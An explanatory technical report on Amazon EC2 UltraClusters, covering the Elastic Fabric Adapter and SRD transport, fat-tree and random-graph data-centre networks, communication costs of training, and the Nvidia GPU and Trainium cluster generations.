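# Amazon EC2 UltraClusters: the networks and machines on which AWS trains large AI models

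## What an UltraCluster is and what its network must do

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, rents out servers, which it calls instances, through Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2). Some instances hold accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. The large types have eight Nvidia GPUs or sixteen of Amazon's Trainium chips. An EC2 UltraCluster is a group of thousands of these instances that AWS places close together and joins with a high-capacity network, so that a customer can train one model on many of them at once.

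AWS's product page, *Amazon EC2 UltraClusters*, defines an UltraCluster as a group of instances in a single Availability Zone, which is one or more data centres that AWS runs as an isolated location within a region. The instances communicate through the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), a network device that lets programs send data without going through the operating system. The adapters connect to what AWS calls a "petabit-scale nonblocking network", meaning one in which every instance can send and receive at full speed at the same time. The instances also have access to shared storage, a managed version of the Lustre file system, which supercomputing centres use to feed data to many machines in parallel.

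The term "petabit-scale" indicates the network's capacity to within an order of magnitude at best. A petabit per second is a million gigabits per second. AWS's P4d instance, with Nvidia's A100 GPUs, has 400 gigabits per second of EFA bandwidth, so 2,500 of them at full speed produce one petabit per second. The later P5, with H100 GPUs, has 3,200 gigabits per second, so 313 instances produce the same total, and thousands need several petabits per second. The product page lists no measured throughput and no instance count for any actual cluster.

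AWS advertises all this as pay-as-you-go, with no setup, but customers usually have to reserve newer machines. AWS first offered its Trainium2 instances (AWS, *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances are generally available*, 2024) and its largest Blackwell GPU systems (AWS, *Amazon P6e-GB200 UltraServers now available for the highest GPU performance in EC2*, 2025) through Capacity Blocks, which reserve accelerators for a fixed period.

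The one-zone limit is a hard technical rule. According to the AWS user guide, *Elastic Fabric Adapter for AI/ML and HPC workloads on Amazon EC2*, EFA traffic cannot cross Availability Zones or leave a customer's virtual private cloud (the isolated network that AWS gives each account). Ordinary internet-protocol traffic from the same instance can do both, so instances in different zones can still exchange data, but only over this conventional path, which AWS describes as slower and less consistent. The guide also rules out EFA traffic between P4d instances and other types, so a customer cannot use old A100 machines to enlarge a cluster of new GPUs.

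A zone can contain several buildings, which matters for Project Rainier, the Trainium2 cluster that AWS built for the AI company Anthropic. AWS also uses the word "zone" loosely. It launched the Blackwell systems in a "Local Zone" in Dallas, an outpost of its Northern Virginia region. The definition does require the machines to be near each other on one EFA network.

### Why training loads the network

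A large model does not fit in the memory of one accelerator, and one accelerator would take far too long to process the training data. Engineers therefore split the work in two ways. In model parallelism, several accelerators each hold part of the model and exchange intermediate results while they process the same text. In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process different text. At the end of a step, each copy has its own gradients, the numbers that indicate how each parameter should change. The copies must add up or average their gradients before any of them can update, or they would become different models.

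Adding up the gradients is a collective operation, a communication step in which many accelerators exchange or sum data. In this operation, called all-reduce, each accelerator contributes a list of numbers and receives the sum of all the lists.

Two networks carry this traffic. The scale-up network links accelerators inside one instance, or across a few instances wired together as an UltraServer. Nvidia's version is NVLink and Amazon's is NeuronLink. The scale-out network, which in an UltraCluster is the EFA network, joins instances or UltraServers across the whole cluster. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives 450 gigabytes per second per H100 GPU over NVLink, against 50 over InfiniBand, a common scale-out network. The same ninefold gap applies to a P5 instance, whose EFA bandwidth of 3,200 gigabits per second works out to 50 gigabytes per second for each of its eight GPUs. Engineers therefore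 try to keep model-parallel traffic on the scale-up links and leave the gradient sums to the scale-out network. Linking more accelerators in a scale-up network helps, but SemiAnalysis notes that every AI cluster that does this still uses a scale-out network as well.

An example gives a sense of the load. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and two bytes per gradient, which makes 140 gigabytes to sum. Suppose each instance has already summed the gradients of its own accelerators over the fast internal links, so that the instances are the participants. A common method is the ring all-reduce:

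1. Each of the N instances cuts its 140 gigabytes into N pieces.
2. Each instance sends one piece to the next instance in the ring, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. After N − 1 rounds every instance holds one finished piece of the total.
3. The finished pieces travel round the ring for another N − 1 rounds, until everyone has all of them.

Each instance sends 2(N − 1) pieces of 140/N gigabytes each, for a total of 280 × (N − 1)/N gigabytes. For any large cluster this is about 280 gigabytes (279.7 with a thousand instances). The transfer takes 5.6 seconds at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second and 0.7 seconds at 3,200 gigabits per second.

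Whether 0.7 seconds is short depends on how long the arithmetic takes. Training needs roughly six operations per parameter per token (a token is a word or part of a word), so a step on four million tokens needs about 1.7 × 10^18 operations. SemiAnalysis puts the peak of a Trainium2 chip at 667 trillion operations per second. If 8,000 of those chips, or 500 instances, reach 40% of their peak, the step takes about 0.8 seconds. The four million tokens and the 40% are assumptions chosen to be plausible. The chips would sit idle for almost nine-tenths of the time on a 400-gigabit network, and for nearly half of it even on a 3,200-gigabit one.

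Real training jobs lose less time to communication than this example suggests, because engineers use two standard techniques that it leaves out. They often split the model itself across several instances, so that each instance holds and sums only part of the 140 gigabytes. They also overlap communication with computation, sending the gradients of the last layers while the chips still work on the earlier ones. The example also omits gradient sharding, in which each instance keeps only its own slice of the finished sum. Sharding saves memory, but total traffic stays about the same because the instances must then send one another the updated parameters. In other respects the example understates the time, because it assumes that every link runs at its full rated speed and that messages arrive without delay. A ring of a thousand instances has 1,998 rounds, so a delay of 20 microseconds in each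 would add 40 milliseconds. Because each round waits for the piece from the round before, one link at half speed stretches the whole operation from 0.7 to 1.4 seconds. A training network therefore needs high average bandwidth, and its worst link at any moment must be nearly as good as the rest.

### Fat trees and oversubscription

Most data centres connect their servers with a fat tree. A switch at the top of each rack serves the machines in it. The rack switches connect to a layer of aggregation switches, each serving a group of racks, and a layer of spine switches above them joins the groups. Traffic between distant racks goes up to the spine and back down. The tree is non-blocking if the links at every level add up to the same capacity, and oversubscribed if the upper levels have less. The degree of oversubscription is given by the ratio of capacity between levels.

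*RNG* (Bernardi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AWS's ordinary data-centre network, works through a small example. Twelve rack switches have four ports each, two for servers and two for uplinks. They form four groups of three, and each group has two aggregation switches with one link each to the spine. The racks have 24 links to the aggregation layer, which has only 8 to the spine, so the oversubscription is 3:1. The three racks in a group can send six units of traffic upward, but only two units can leave the group, even when the rest of the network is idle. If every rack sends equally to every other, 108 flows share the 8 spine links. Each flow gets 8/108 of a link, so each rack sends about 0.8 units out of a possible two, and roughly 60% of the racks' upward capacity is unused.

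The speed of a ring all-reduce on this small tree depends on the order in which the ring visits the racks, with each rack as one participant. If it visits them in sequence, only one rack in each group sends to another group. That rack's two units fit through the group's two spine links, so the ring runs at full speed. If every rack's successor is in a different group, six units must share those two links, and the time rises from 0.7 seconds to 2.1. Careful placement can therefore prevent this slowdown on an oversubscribed tree for a single ring. It is much harder when a job runs several overlapping rings, when a spare in another rack replaces a failed machine, or when the model's design requires all-to-all exchanges. A non-blocking network removes most of this problem.

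A non-blocking network costs more to build. With the same four-port switches, a non-blocking tree of three layers connects at most 8 racks and 16 server ports, using 20 switches. The oversubscribed tree above connects 24 server ports with 22 switches. The non-blocking tree uses about a third more switches per server port, and it would need a fourth layer to reach twelve racks. Bernardi and colleagues call non-blocking fabrics prohibitively expensive at scale and write that organisations tend to build oversubscribed ones, accepting the risk of congestion even for demanding work. If UltraClusters are non-blocking, as AWS states, AWS pays for network capacity that most data centres go without.

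### AWS's ordinary network is a different one

That same paper describes Resilient Network Graphs (RNG), a new design for AWS's general data centres. RNG is easy to confuse with the UltraCluster network because AWS announced it during a period of heavy AI construction. It drops the aggregation and spine layers and connects the rack switches directly to one another in a quasi-random pattern. Mathematicians have long known that in such graphs any group of switches has many links leading out of it, so traffic can use capacity that a tree-shaped network would leave unused.

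AWS developed the ShuffleBox, an unpowered optical unit that shuffles the connections internally, to avoid a tangle of random cables across the building. Its engineers also wrote a protocol named Spraypoint to find routes without a hierarchy. The first switch sends packets out through randomly chosen neighbours, and the packets then travel via selected waypoints to their destination.

At equal oversubscription, Bernardi and colleagues find RNG 9 to 45% cheaper than a fat tree, counting switches but not cables or other passive parts. Comandur (2026), a co-author of the paper, gives a much bigger reduction, 69% fewer routers, in *How flat is replacing fat in AWS data center networks*, an article for Amazon's science site. The paper's range is safer to use because its basis of comparison is explicit. The 45% saving applies to a network with 3:1 oversubscription, but the saving is low for a non-blocking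 network because a non-blocking tree strands no capacity. An UltraCluster would therefore gain less from RNG than an ordinary data centre does, even if RNG suited training traffic.

RNG is now AWS's standard network design for new general-purpose data centres. The first production network went live near Dublin at the end of 2024, and RNG became the default in April 2026, according to InfoQ's *AWS Replaces Fat-Tree Data Center Networks with Random Graph Theory* (2026). Amazon's own account, *The radical network redesign* (Rodger, 2026), reports that the design reached Spain and Germany in 2025, with a goal of reaching most of the company's data centres during 2026. That goal seems hard to reconcile with Fierce Network's *AWS turns flat network theory into hyperscale reality*, in which Matt Rehder, AWS's vice-president of network engineering, explains that existing sites will keep their old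 networks until their routers are due for replacement.

AI training was outside the design from the start. Bernardi and colleagues leave it for future work, on the grounds that large training jobs may want particular topologies, such as trees that connect the same-numbered GPU of every server to the same switch, and may want islands of high local capacity like the groups in the miniature tree. A flat random graph has no islands larger than a rack. Rehder gave WIRED a similar reason, in an interview that IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Inside Amazon’s new data center network architecture* (2026) quotes: training traffic is "far more coordinated and centrally orchestrated" and does not resemble a random graph. (The blog's own commentary goes on to credit RNG with direct benefits for AI training clusters, which is hard to square with that.)

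In the paper's simulations, RNG beat a fat tree by as much as 30% when a large group of racks exchanged data among themselves, the category in which the paper places all-reduce. The fat tree won by 5 to 10% when fewer than a tenth of the racks took part. It also won when fewer than 40% of the racks each sent all their data to a single partner, a pattern much like a ring all-reduce between racks. Bernardi and colleagues accept these losses because they arise only when all the servers in a rack act in unison, which is rare in a data centre shared by many customers but normal in a training cluster. However, both simulated networks were oversubscribed at 3:1, so the results do not establish how RNG would compare with the non-blocking network of an UltraCluster.

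AWS has meanwhile developed its AI networks separately. In July 2025 it described a third generation of UltraClusters with a single fabric for its largest data centres, up to 40% less power use and over 80% less cabling, according to insideHPC's *AWS Announces AI Servers with NVIDIA Blackwell* (2025). That power saving is unrelated to the 40% cut in network power that AWS expects from RNG. Other companies have also flattened their AI networks, but Fierce Network describes Microsoft's Fairwater and Google's Virgo designs as having two tiers, compared with RNG's one.

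It is unclear whether AWS has since extended RNG to AI clusters. In June 2026 InfoQ still described it as the default for non-GPU building only, and the improvements Rehder outlined to Fierce Network for the next two years concern easier deployment, cost and power. The latest possible reference to RNG is in 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese trade report on AWS's keynote of 3 December 2026, whose opening summary mentions a data-centre network modelled on the brain and a fibre shuffle box that uses no power. The box is very probably the ShuffleBox, but the summary does not connect it with GPU or Trainium clusters, so it is not evidence that AWS has extended RNG to them.

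## The Nvidia GPU clusters and the Elastic Fabric Adapter

AWS has built UltraClusters from four generations of Nvidia GPUs. It released the P4d instance, with A100 GPUs, in 2020 and the P5, with H100s, in 2023. The Blackwell generation, from 2025 on, comes as P6 instances with eight GPUs each and as P6e UltraServers, in which NVLink connects up to 72. AWS released the P7 generation, with Rubin GPUs, in the same two forms on 1 December 2026.

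The cluster sizes usually quoted are over 4,000 GPUs for P4d and up to 20,000 for P5. For P6e, AWS's *New Amazon EC2 P6e-GB200 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs* gives only "tens of thousands of GPUs". *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (Buck, 2026), Nvidia's announcement of P7, gives no maximum. The quoted sizes are round advertising figures, not counts of real clusters. At least one training run used 13,760 A100s, more than three times the size quoted for P4d, so that figure was not a limit.

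The network bandwidth of each machine is better documented.

| Machine | GPUs | EFA bandwidth (Gbps) | Per GPU (Gbps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4d | 8 A100 | 400 | 50 |
| P5 | 8 H100 | 3,200 | 400 |
| P6-B200 | 8 Blackwell | 3,200 | 400 |
| P6-B300 | 8 Blackwell Ultra | 6,400 | 800 |
| P6e-GB200 | 72 Blackwell | 28,800 | 400 |
| P7-VeraRubin | 72 Rubin | 115,200 | 1,600 |

The P6-B300 figure comes from AWS (2026), which says it is twice the P6-B200's. The P7 figure comes from a news summary, AiSeek's *AWS makes Vera Rubin UltraServers generally available* (2026), but it is consistent with what AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, announced at the company's December conference. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* that Garman said the newest network card runs at up to 1.6 terabits per second, and 72 times 1.6 is 115.2.

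Bandwidth per GPU rose eightfold from P4d to P5, then stayed at 400 gigabits per second for the first Blackwell machines. A Blackwell GPU does about two and a half times as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so these machines had less scale-out bandwidth relative to their compute. The P6e partly makes up for this with its 72-GPU NVLink group, which keeps more of the traffic off EFA. P7 raises the ratio of network bandwidth to compute again. Buck says the P7 UltraServer has 2.3 times the GPU compute of its predecessor, the P6e-GB300, while Garman said it has nearly twice the training performance. Garman's figure is probably the better guide for customers, since training speed also depends on memory and communication.

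The bandwidth comes from AWS's own Nitro network cards, which contain the EFA hardware. AWS announced the first generation of EFA in 2018, at 100 gigabits per second per card. The second, in 2022, doubled that and cut the delay within the card and the server's software by 30%, according to AWS's *Second generation EFA*. The third and fourth generations came with the H200 version of the P5 and with the P6-B200, and the fifth came with P7. Software changes during 2022 also sped up all-reduce on unchanged P4d hardware by 50% for small messages and 10% for large ones, in AWS's own tests on 128 GPUs. Training with PyTorch's sharding library became 18% faster, and training with Nvidia's Megatron-LM became 8% faster.

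### How SRD moves data

EFA uses a transport protocol that AWS designed, the Scalable Reliable Datagram (SRD). It addresses a weakness in how ordinary data-centre switches spread traffic. A switch with several equally good routes picks one for each flow by applying a hash function to the packet headers. Packets of one flow then stay in order, but two heavy flows can land on the same link while the links beside it are idle. The engineers who built SRD describe their alternative in Shalev, Ayoub and colleagues (2020), in *A Cloud-Optimized Transport Protocol for Elastic and Scalable HPC*. It works as follows:

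1. The Nitro card spreads the packets of a single flow over many paths. It does this by changing the outer header of each packet, so that unmodified switches hash the packets onto different routes. Bouffler, in *In the search for performance, there's more than one way*, gives the number as 64 paths at a time, chosen from hundreds or thousands. Memory on the card sets the limit.
2. The card measures the round-trip time on each path and steers packets away from slow ones.
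3. When a packet goes missing, the card quickly sends it again. If the original path has failed, the card uses another one immediately. Waiting for the switches to agree on new routes would take 100 to 1,000 times as long.
4. If round-trip times rise on most paths, or packets get through more slowly than the card sends them, the card reduces its sending rate. Choosing other paths would not help in this case, because the usual cause is many senders converging on one receiver.
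5. The receiving card hands packets to the server in whatever order they arrive. Software above it restores the order where the application needs it.

TCP, the internet's standard transport, delivers a continuous stream of bytes, so one lost packet holds up everything behind it, and TCP waits a long time before resending. Shalev and colleagues put the resulting delays at 50 milliseconds to several seconds, which is disastrous when thousands of accelerators are waiting for the slowest one. InfiniBand is much faster than TCP but also normally delivers in order. AWS considered running InfiniBand's transport over Ethernet, known as RoCE, but rejected it because RoCE relies on switches pausing their neighbours when buffers fill up. In a very large network, those pauses spread congestion and occasionally cause deadlock. RoCE would also have left each flow on a single path.

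Bouffler says that giving up in-order delivery reduced the 99th-percentile delay about tenfold. Other companies have since taken a similar approach. MRC, a transport from OpenAI that runs on the newest cards from other manufacturers, also combines many paths with unordered delivery, according to UCCL, a research project on network software for AI.

### The 2020 tests

Shalev and colleagues compared SRD with TCP on the same AWS servers, at 100 gigabits per second. In one experiment, four servers ran twelve processes each, and all 48 processes sent data to a fifth server at about the same moment. The ideal completion time is the time the receiver's link would need if it were fully busy and all flows shared it equally. SRD came close to the ideal at every transfer size, with little variation. TCP's slowest flows took 3 to 20 times the ideal time.

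For 2-megabyte transfers, the ideal time is 7.7 milliseconds (96 megabytes through one 100-gigabit link). TCP waits at least 50 milliseconds before it resends a lost packet, so a single loss added more than six times the ideal time. But even TCP flows that finished in under 50 milliseconds often took three times the ideal, so timeouts were only part of the problem. The rest came from uneven throughput, which appeared in a second measurement with continuous sending. Each flow's fair share was about 2 gigabits per second. The SRD flows stayed near that, while the TCP flows varied widely from second to second, and some averaged far below it.

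In the other experiment, each of eight servers in one rack sent data to its own partner in another rack, so there was no bottleneck at the receiver. Each server ran 16 processes, and the links between racks were only half loaded, so perfect balancing would have prevented congestion. TCP's average completion time was 50% above the expected value, and its slowest flows took 10 to 100 times as long as expected, because the hashing had put too many flows on some links. SRD's median was 15% above the ideal, and its slowest flow finished sooner than TCP's average.

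The results are good evidence for spreading packets over many paths. The second experiment is directly relevant to UltraClusters because it shows that a non-blocking network can still become congested if the transport protocol uses it badly. But the results are weak evidence about training clusters, because TCP ran with default settings, no test used more than 16 servers, and none included InfiniBand, which a customer building a training cluster would otherwise have bought.

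### The switch network

The Nitro cards choose among the paths that the switches provide. AWS calls its recent training network 10p10u, for tens of petabits per second of capacity and under 10 microseconds of delay between servers. AWS's *Powering innovation at scale* gives those figures and reports that the network supports more than 20,000 GPUs and that AWS installed 3 million network links in 2024.

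The numbers do not all describe the same cluster. At 400 gigabits per second each, 20,000 GPUs can send a total of 8 petabits per second. Even 10 petabits per second would take 25,000 GPUs, and 20 would take 50,000. AWS may build the network for many more than 20,000 GPUs, or it may be counting both directions of each link or several layers of switches. The 3 million links must cover many clusters. A P5 has four 100-gigabit EFA connections per GPU, so 20,000 GPUs have 80,000 of them. A non-blocking tree with three layers of links at that speed needs about 240,000 links, so 3 million would be enough for a dozen such trees.

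A network with this many links has failures all the time, so it needs to reroute traffic quickly. A central controller can plan good routes for the whole network but reacts slowly, while switches that choose routes themselves react quickly but have only local information. AWS combines the two in a protocol called Scalable Intent Driven Routing (SIDR), which Converge Digest describes as central planning with distributed decisions in the switches. AWS says SIDR reroutes traffic in under one second. That is fast for a routing protocol, but a training job's whole gradient exchange may also take less than a second, so SRD has to move packets to other paths until the switches have updated their routes.

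Some of the design is meant to make the network faster to build. *Think in Context*, a transcript of the 2024 keynote in which AWS's Peter DeSantis introduced 10p10u, lists trunk connectors that bundle many fibres into one plug, a new optical plug named Firefly, and 54% faster installation.

AWS claims that its third-generation UltraClusters use up to 40% less power and over 80% less cabling. GPU servers draw most of a cluster's electricity, so changes to the network alone are unlikely to have cut the whole cluster's power by that much. The figure is more plausible if it refers only to the network's power. The cabling claim is easier to believe, because bundling fibres reduces the number of cables without removing any links, so AWS could have made the cut without reducing capacity.

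### A training run on 13,760 GPUs

Public accounts of actual training runs on UltraClusters are rare. The best one for the GPU clusters is a single slide in *Constraint-Driven Innovation* (Hamilton, 2024), a talk the Amazon engineer James Hamilton gave at a database conference. It describes training a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with 200 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. The run used 1,720 P4d instances, or 13,760 A100s, and took 48 days, including time lost to faulty machines. It drew 10.3 megawatts and cost about $65 million, or about $33 per instance-hour. That is close to AWS's public on-demand price for a P4d at the time, so it looks like a customer's price rather than Amazon's own cost.

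The slide does not name the model or its owner. Nvidia has described how Amazon trained its Titan models on Nvidia GPUs over EFA, so the model could be a Titan, but that is only a reasonable guess.

These figures imply that the run used its GPUs at about 27% of their peak speed. At six operations per parameter per token, the training needed 4.8 × 10^24 operations. An A100 has a peak of 312 trillion operations per second, so 13,760 of them could have done 1.78 × 10^25 in 48 days.

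The 400-gigabit network probably does not account for most of the other 73%. The engineers split the model into 40 consecutive stages, with one instance per stage, and ran 43 copies of this pipeline in parallel. Each instance held 5 billion parameters, or 10 gigabytes of gradients at two bytes each. A ring all-reduce across 43 copies sends 19.5 gigabytes per instance, which takes 0.4 seconds at full speed. At about 4 million tokens per step, training took a million steps of 4.1 seconds each, so the gradient exchange needed less than a tenth of the time even if none of it overlapped with computation.

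The pipeline itself is a more likely cause. Later stages sit idle at the start of each step until the first data reaches them, and earlier stages sit idle at the end. Each pipeline received about 93,000 tokens per step, or 45 sequences if each had 2,048 tokens (an assumption, since the length isn't on the slide). In the simplest schedule, 45 sequences take 84 time slots to pass through 40 stages, so each instance is idle 46% of the time. Better schedules reduce the idle time, and the slide doesn't show which schedule the engineers used. Still, idle time on that scale would explain much of the gap, and faults and ordinary inefficiency could explain the rest.

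### Mixture-of-experts traffic

Dense models suit EFA because they exchange large blocks of data between fixed partners. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which are harder for the network to handle. Such a model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, spread over different GPUs, and sends each token to only a few of them, for example eight. Each mixture-of-experts layer must send tokens to their experts and then collect the results. The data for one token is about 7 kilobytes (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *UCCL-EP*), and its destination is unknown until it is sent.

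EFA was poorly suited to this at first. At the end of 2025 it could not run DeepEP, a widely used library from the Chinese company DeepSeek that lets the GPU operate an Nvidia network card directly. DeepEP writes the tokens to the receiver and then updates a counter there to signal that they have arrived. With SRD the signal can arrive before the tokens, and the receiver would then read memory that is still empty or out of date. EFA cards also had no hardware support for the counter updates.

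Small messages caused a separate problem. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the AI search company Perplexity, compared EFA on H200 servers with Nvidia's ConnectX-7 card on H100 servers. Both setups had 400 gigabits per second per GPU. The table gives the speeds each reached with batches of small writes.

| Size of each write | EFA (Gbps) | ConnectX-7 (Gbps) |
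|---|---|---|
| 1 KiB | 17 | 91 |
| 8 KiB | 138 | 320 |
| 16 KiB | 274 | 367 |
| 64 KiB | 364 | 370 |

EFA completed about 2.1 million writes per second at every size up to 16 KiB, so its throughput grew in proportion to the size of the write. ConnectX-7 completed 11.1 million of the smallest writes per second. To fill a 400-gigabit connection with 7-kilobyte tokens, a GPU must send about 7 million per second, so EFA's 2.1 million would leave more than two-thirds of the connection unused. Mao and colleagues traced the same limit to EFA's firmware and report that AWS was working on a fix. The limit hardly affects dense training, which sends larger pieces. With a thousand instances, the pieces in the previous section's 70-billion-parameter example are 140 megabytes, or 17.5 megabytes per GPU, and Licker and colleagues found that single writes of 16 MiB were enough to saturate the connection.

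Both groups worked around the ordering problem by having the server's CPU operate the network card for the GPU. Each write can carry a 32-bit number that the receiving CPU reads. Perplexity's library counts these numbers and releases the data once it reaches the expected count, so the order of arrival no longer matters. UCCL-EP uses them to hold back each signal until the tokens it refers to have arrived.

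To deal with the small messages, Perplexity's engineers packed tokens together. The GPUs first exchange token counts, and each then needs at most two writes per remote GPU to dispatch its tokens. To hide the delay of that exchange, each GPU immediately sends its first tokens to a reserved buffer. UCCL-EP keeps the tokens separate in its low-latency mode. In its high-throughput mode it groups them, and if several experts on one server need the same token, it sends that token over EFA once and copies it over NVLink.

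With its new library, Perplexity ran the model DeepSeek-V3 on 64 GPUs over EFA at 67 tokens per second with a batch size of 2, and at 32 tokens per second with a batch size of 32. Its older library had reached 21 and 5. The same model on 64 H100s with ConnectX-7 reached 78 and 36, so EFA was 11 to 17% slower across the batch sizes tested. The slowdown due to the network may be somewhat greater, since the EFA machines had a newer GPU with faster memory.

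Mao and colleagues tested UCCL-EP on 32 GPUs on AWS. Perplexity's library was faster for small batches of 128 tokens, but UCCL-EP cut dispatch time by a factor of up to 2.3 for medium and large ones. In a full serving test with Qwen3, UCCL-EP processed 62,000 tokens per second, compared with 44,000 for Nvidia's standard communication library.

These are the best outside measurements of EFA, though AWS sponsored the UCCL-EP work, supplied one of its co-authors, and advised Perplexity. They cover running models rather than training them, on at most 64 GPUs. The only training experiment in either paper ran on AMD GPUs outside AWS. The large-batch results are more relevant to training, which also processes many tokens at a time.

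Newer machines should ease the problem in two ways. Licker and colleagues expect 72-GPU NVLink groups such as the P6e's to keep mixture-of-experts traffic off the scale-out network entirely, at least where the experts fit within one group. The P7's network card also has, according to Garman, ten times the message rate and four times the bandwidth of its predecessor. If the predecessor's message rate was about the same as that of the EFA that Perplexity tested, the new card would handle 21 million messages per second. Filling a 1.6-terabit connection with 7-kilobyte tokens takes 28 million messages per second, so even tokens sent one per message could fill three-quarters of it, compared with less than a third before.

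## The Trainium clusters and UltraServers

Amazon also builds UltraClusters from Trainium, an accelerator designed by its chip group, Annapurna Labs. The main motive is cost. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), puts Nvidia's typical gross margin at about 75%, so only about a quarter of the price of an Nvidia system covers the cost of making it. Amazon still pays the factories and memory makers behind Trainium, but it avoids most of that markup. It now hopes to undercut Nvidia outside AWS too. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to sell Trainium3 there from 2027.

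A Trainium cluster uses the same EFA scale-out network as the GPU clusters but a different scale-up network, NeuronLink. NeuronLink runs over PCI Express, the standard connection between components inside a server. Nvidia's NVLink sends all traffic through switches, whereas NeuronLink, up to Trainium2, connected chips directly to one another, so the layout of the wires determined which kinds of traffic were fast.

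Chip counts in Trainium and GPU clusters are not comparable. AWS rated its first Trainium instance, which has 16 chips, at 1.4 times the 16-bit speed of a P4d, which has eight A100s, so one Trainium chip has about two-thirds the speed of an A100.

### Announced cluster sizes

| Generation | Largest scale-up group (chips) | EFA bandwidth per chip (Gbps) | Announced maximum cluster (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
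| Trn1 (2022) | 16 | 50 | 30,000 |
| Trn2 (2024) | 64 | 200 | 100,000 |
| Trn3 (2025) | 144 | 200 | 1,000,000 |

All three maximums come from Amazon, but they differ in status. AWS's product page *Amazon EC2 Trn1 Instances* lists "6 exaflops" of compute for the 30,000 chips, or 6 × 10^18 operations per second. That figure is the peak speed of one chip multiplied by 30,000, not a measurement. The 100,000 for Trn2 comes from Amazon's press release *AWS Graviton4 is the most powerful and energy-efficient AWS processor to date* (2023), which presented it as an intention a year before the launch. At launch, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Instances and Trn2 UltraServers for AI/ML training and inference* mentioned only "tens of thousands" of chips on one network.

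Amazon gave the figure of one million chips when it announced Trainium3 in December 2025, and described it as ten times the previous generation. The same announcement reported more than 500,000 Trainium2 chips in Project Rainier, so the tenfold increase must refer to the old advertised limit of 100,000, and the million is probably a limit too.

The limit is at least plausible. A non-blocking tree with three layers of switches connects k³/4 endpoints, where k is the number of ports per switch (16 endpoints for the four-port switches in the earlier example). Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that AWS divides its switches into ports of 100 gigabits per second, where most operators use 400 or 800. A 12.8-terabit switch then has 128 ports, and three layers connect 524,288 endpoints. A 25.6-terabit switch has 256 ports, enough for 4.2 million endpoints. Since a Trainium3 chip usually has 200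 gigabits per second of EFA bandwidth, AWS would need two such trees, with one link from each chip to each tree. The drawback is that small ports make the cabling so complex that AWS uses a custom optical system to manage it.

### The 64-chip torus

The Trn2 UltraServer joins four instances of 16 chips each. Inside each instance, the chips form a two-dimensional torus, a four-by-four grid in which every row and column closes into a ring. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Architecture* explains that chips at the same position in the four instances form further rings. The four instances together form a 4 × 4 × 4 torus in which each chip has six direct neighbours, two along each axis.

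No two chips are more than six hops apart. Each chip can be described by three coordinates from 0 to 3, one for each axis. The four positions along an axis form a ring, so a message from position 0 reaches positions 1 and 3 in one hop and position 2 in two. The farthest chip from (0,0,0) is therefore (2,2,2), which is two hops away along each axis. Of the other 62 chips, six are one hop away, 15 are two, 20 are three, 15 are four and six are five. The average distance is about three hops.

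The third axis, which connects instances, is also slower. *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) reports that each link inside an instance carries 128 gigabytes per second in each direction, and each link between instances carries 64. A chip has four links inside its instance and two to other instances, so it can send 4 × 128 + 2 × 64 = 640 gigabytes per second over NeuronLink. AWS's figures, 1,024 inside an instance and 256 between instances, count both directions. Trainium2 had enough connections for 32 chips with equally fast links on all axes, but AWS chose 64 chips with a slower third axis. Even the slower links are much faster than EFA, which provides 25 gigabytes per second per chip.

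This layout suits all-reduce because a ring can visit all 64 chips by moving only between neighbours, so no data has to cross more than one link per round. Tensor parallelism depends on all-reduce because each chip holds a slice of every layer, and the chips must sum their partial results before the next layer can start. Engineers can spread a tensor-parallel model over the whole UltraServer.

UltraServers also speed up data parallelism. In the earlier gradient example, the exchange among 500 separate instances took 0.7 seconds. If the four instances in each UltraServer first combine their gradients over the third axis, only 125 participants remain, each with 12,800 gigabits per second of EFA bandwidth. The exchange over EFA then takes 0.17 seconds and the extra work on NeuronLink takes about 0.1 seconds, which together is less than half the original time.

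Mixture-of-experts models fare much worse, because any chip may need to send tokens to any other. If each chip sends equal amounts to all the others, half of its data must cross between one pair of neighbouring instances and the other pair. The 32 chips in each pair have 32 links to the other pair, at 64 gigabytes per second each, so even with perfect routing each chip can send only about 128 gigabytes per second in total, a fifth of its nominal 640. chiaoi, a practitioner who compared the generations in a set of Japanese slides, gives the same six-hop worst case and also describes all-reduce as fast and traffic between arbitrary chips as slow.

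The torus is also vulnerable to chip failures. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that one dead chip makes all 64 unusable. Assuming that one chip in a thousand is down at any moment and that faults are scattered at random, about 6% of UltraServers would be unusable, compared with 1.6% of separate 16-chip instances. The cables are a smaller risk because the four instances fit into two adjacent racks, close enough to connect with copper, which fails far less often than optical links.

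### Switches and 144 chips

With Trainium3, AWS replaced the torus with a switched network. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* lists two UltraServers, one with 64 chips and one with 144, and recommends both for mixture-of-experts models. AWS calls their links "all-to-all", but with the first switches some pairs of chips are more than one hop apart. Patel and colleagues (2025) explain that these switches have only 20 ports each, too few to reach every chip in a rack. The longest route takes three hops in the 64-chip system and four in the 144-chip one. AWS planned to install 40-port switches later, which would put all the chips in each rack of the smaller system one hop apart.

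The gain in bandwidth matters more than the shorter routes. Each Trainium3 chip can send 512 gigabytes per second into the switches of its own rack, another 512 to chips on its own board, and 128 to the second rack of the UltraServer. If all the chips in one rack exchange tokens evenly, each can therefore send roughly 500 gigabytes per second, about four times the limit of the torus. If the exchange covers both racks, half the data must use the slower connection between them, and the limit falls to about 256. This is why Patel and colleagues advise keeping the experts within one rack and using the connection between racks for tensor parallelism.

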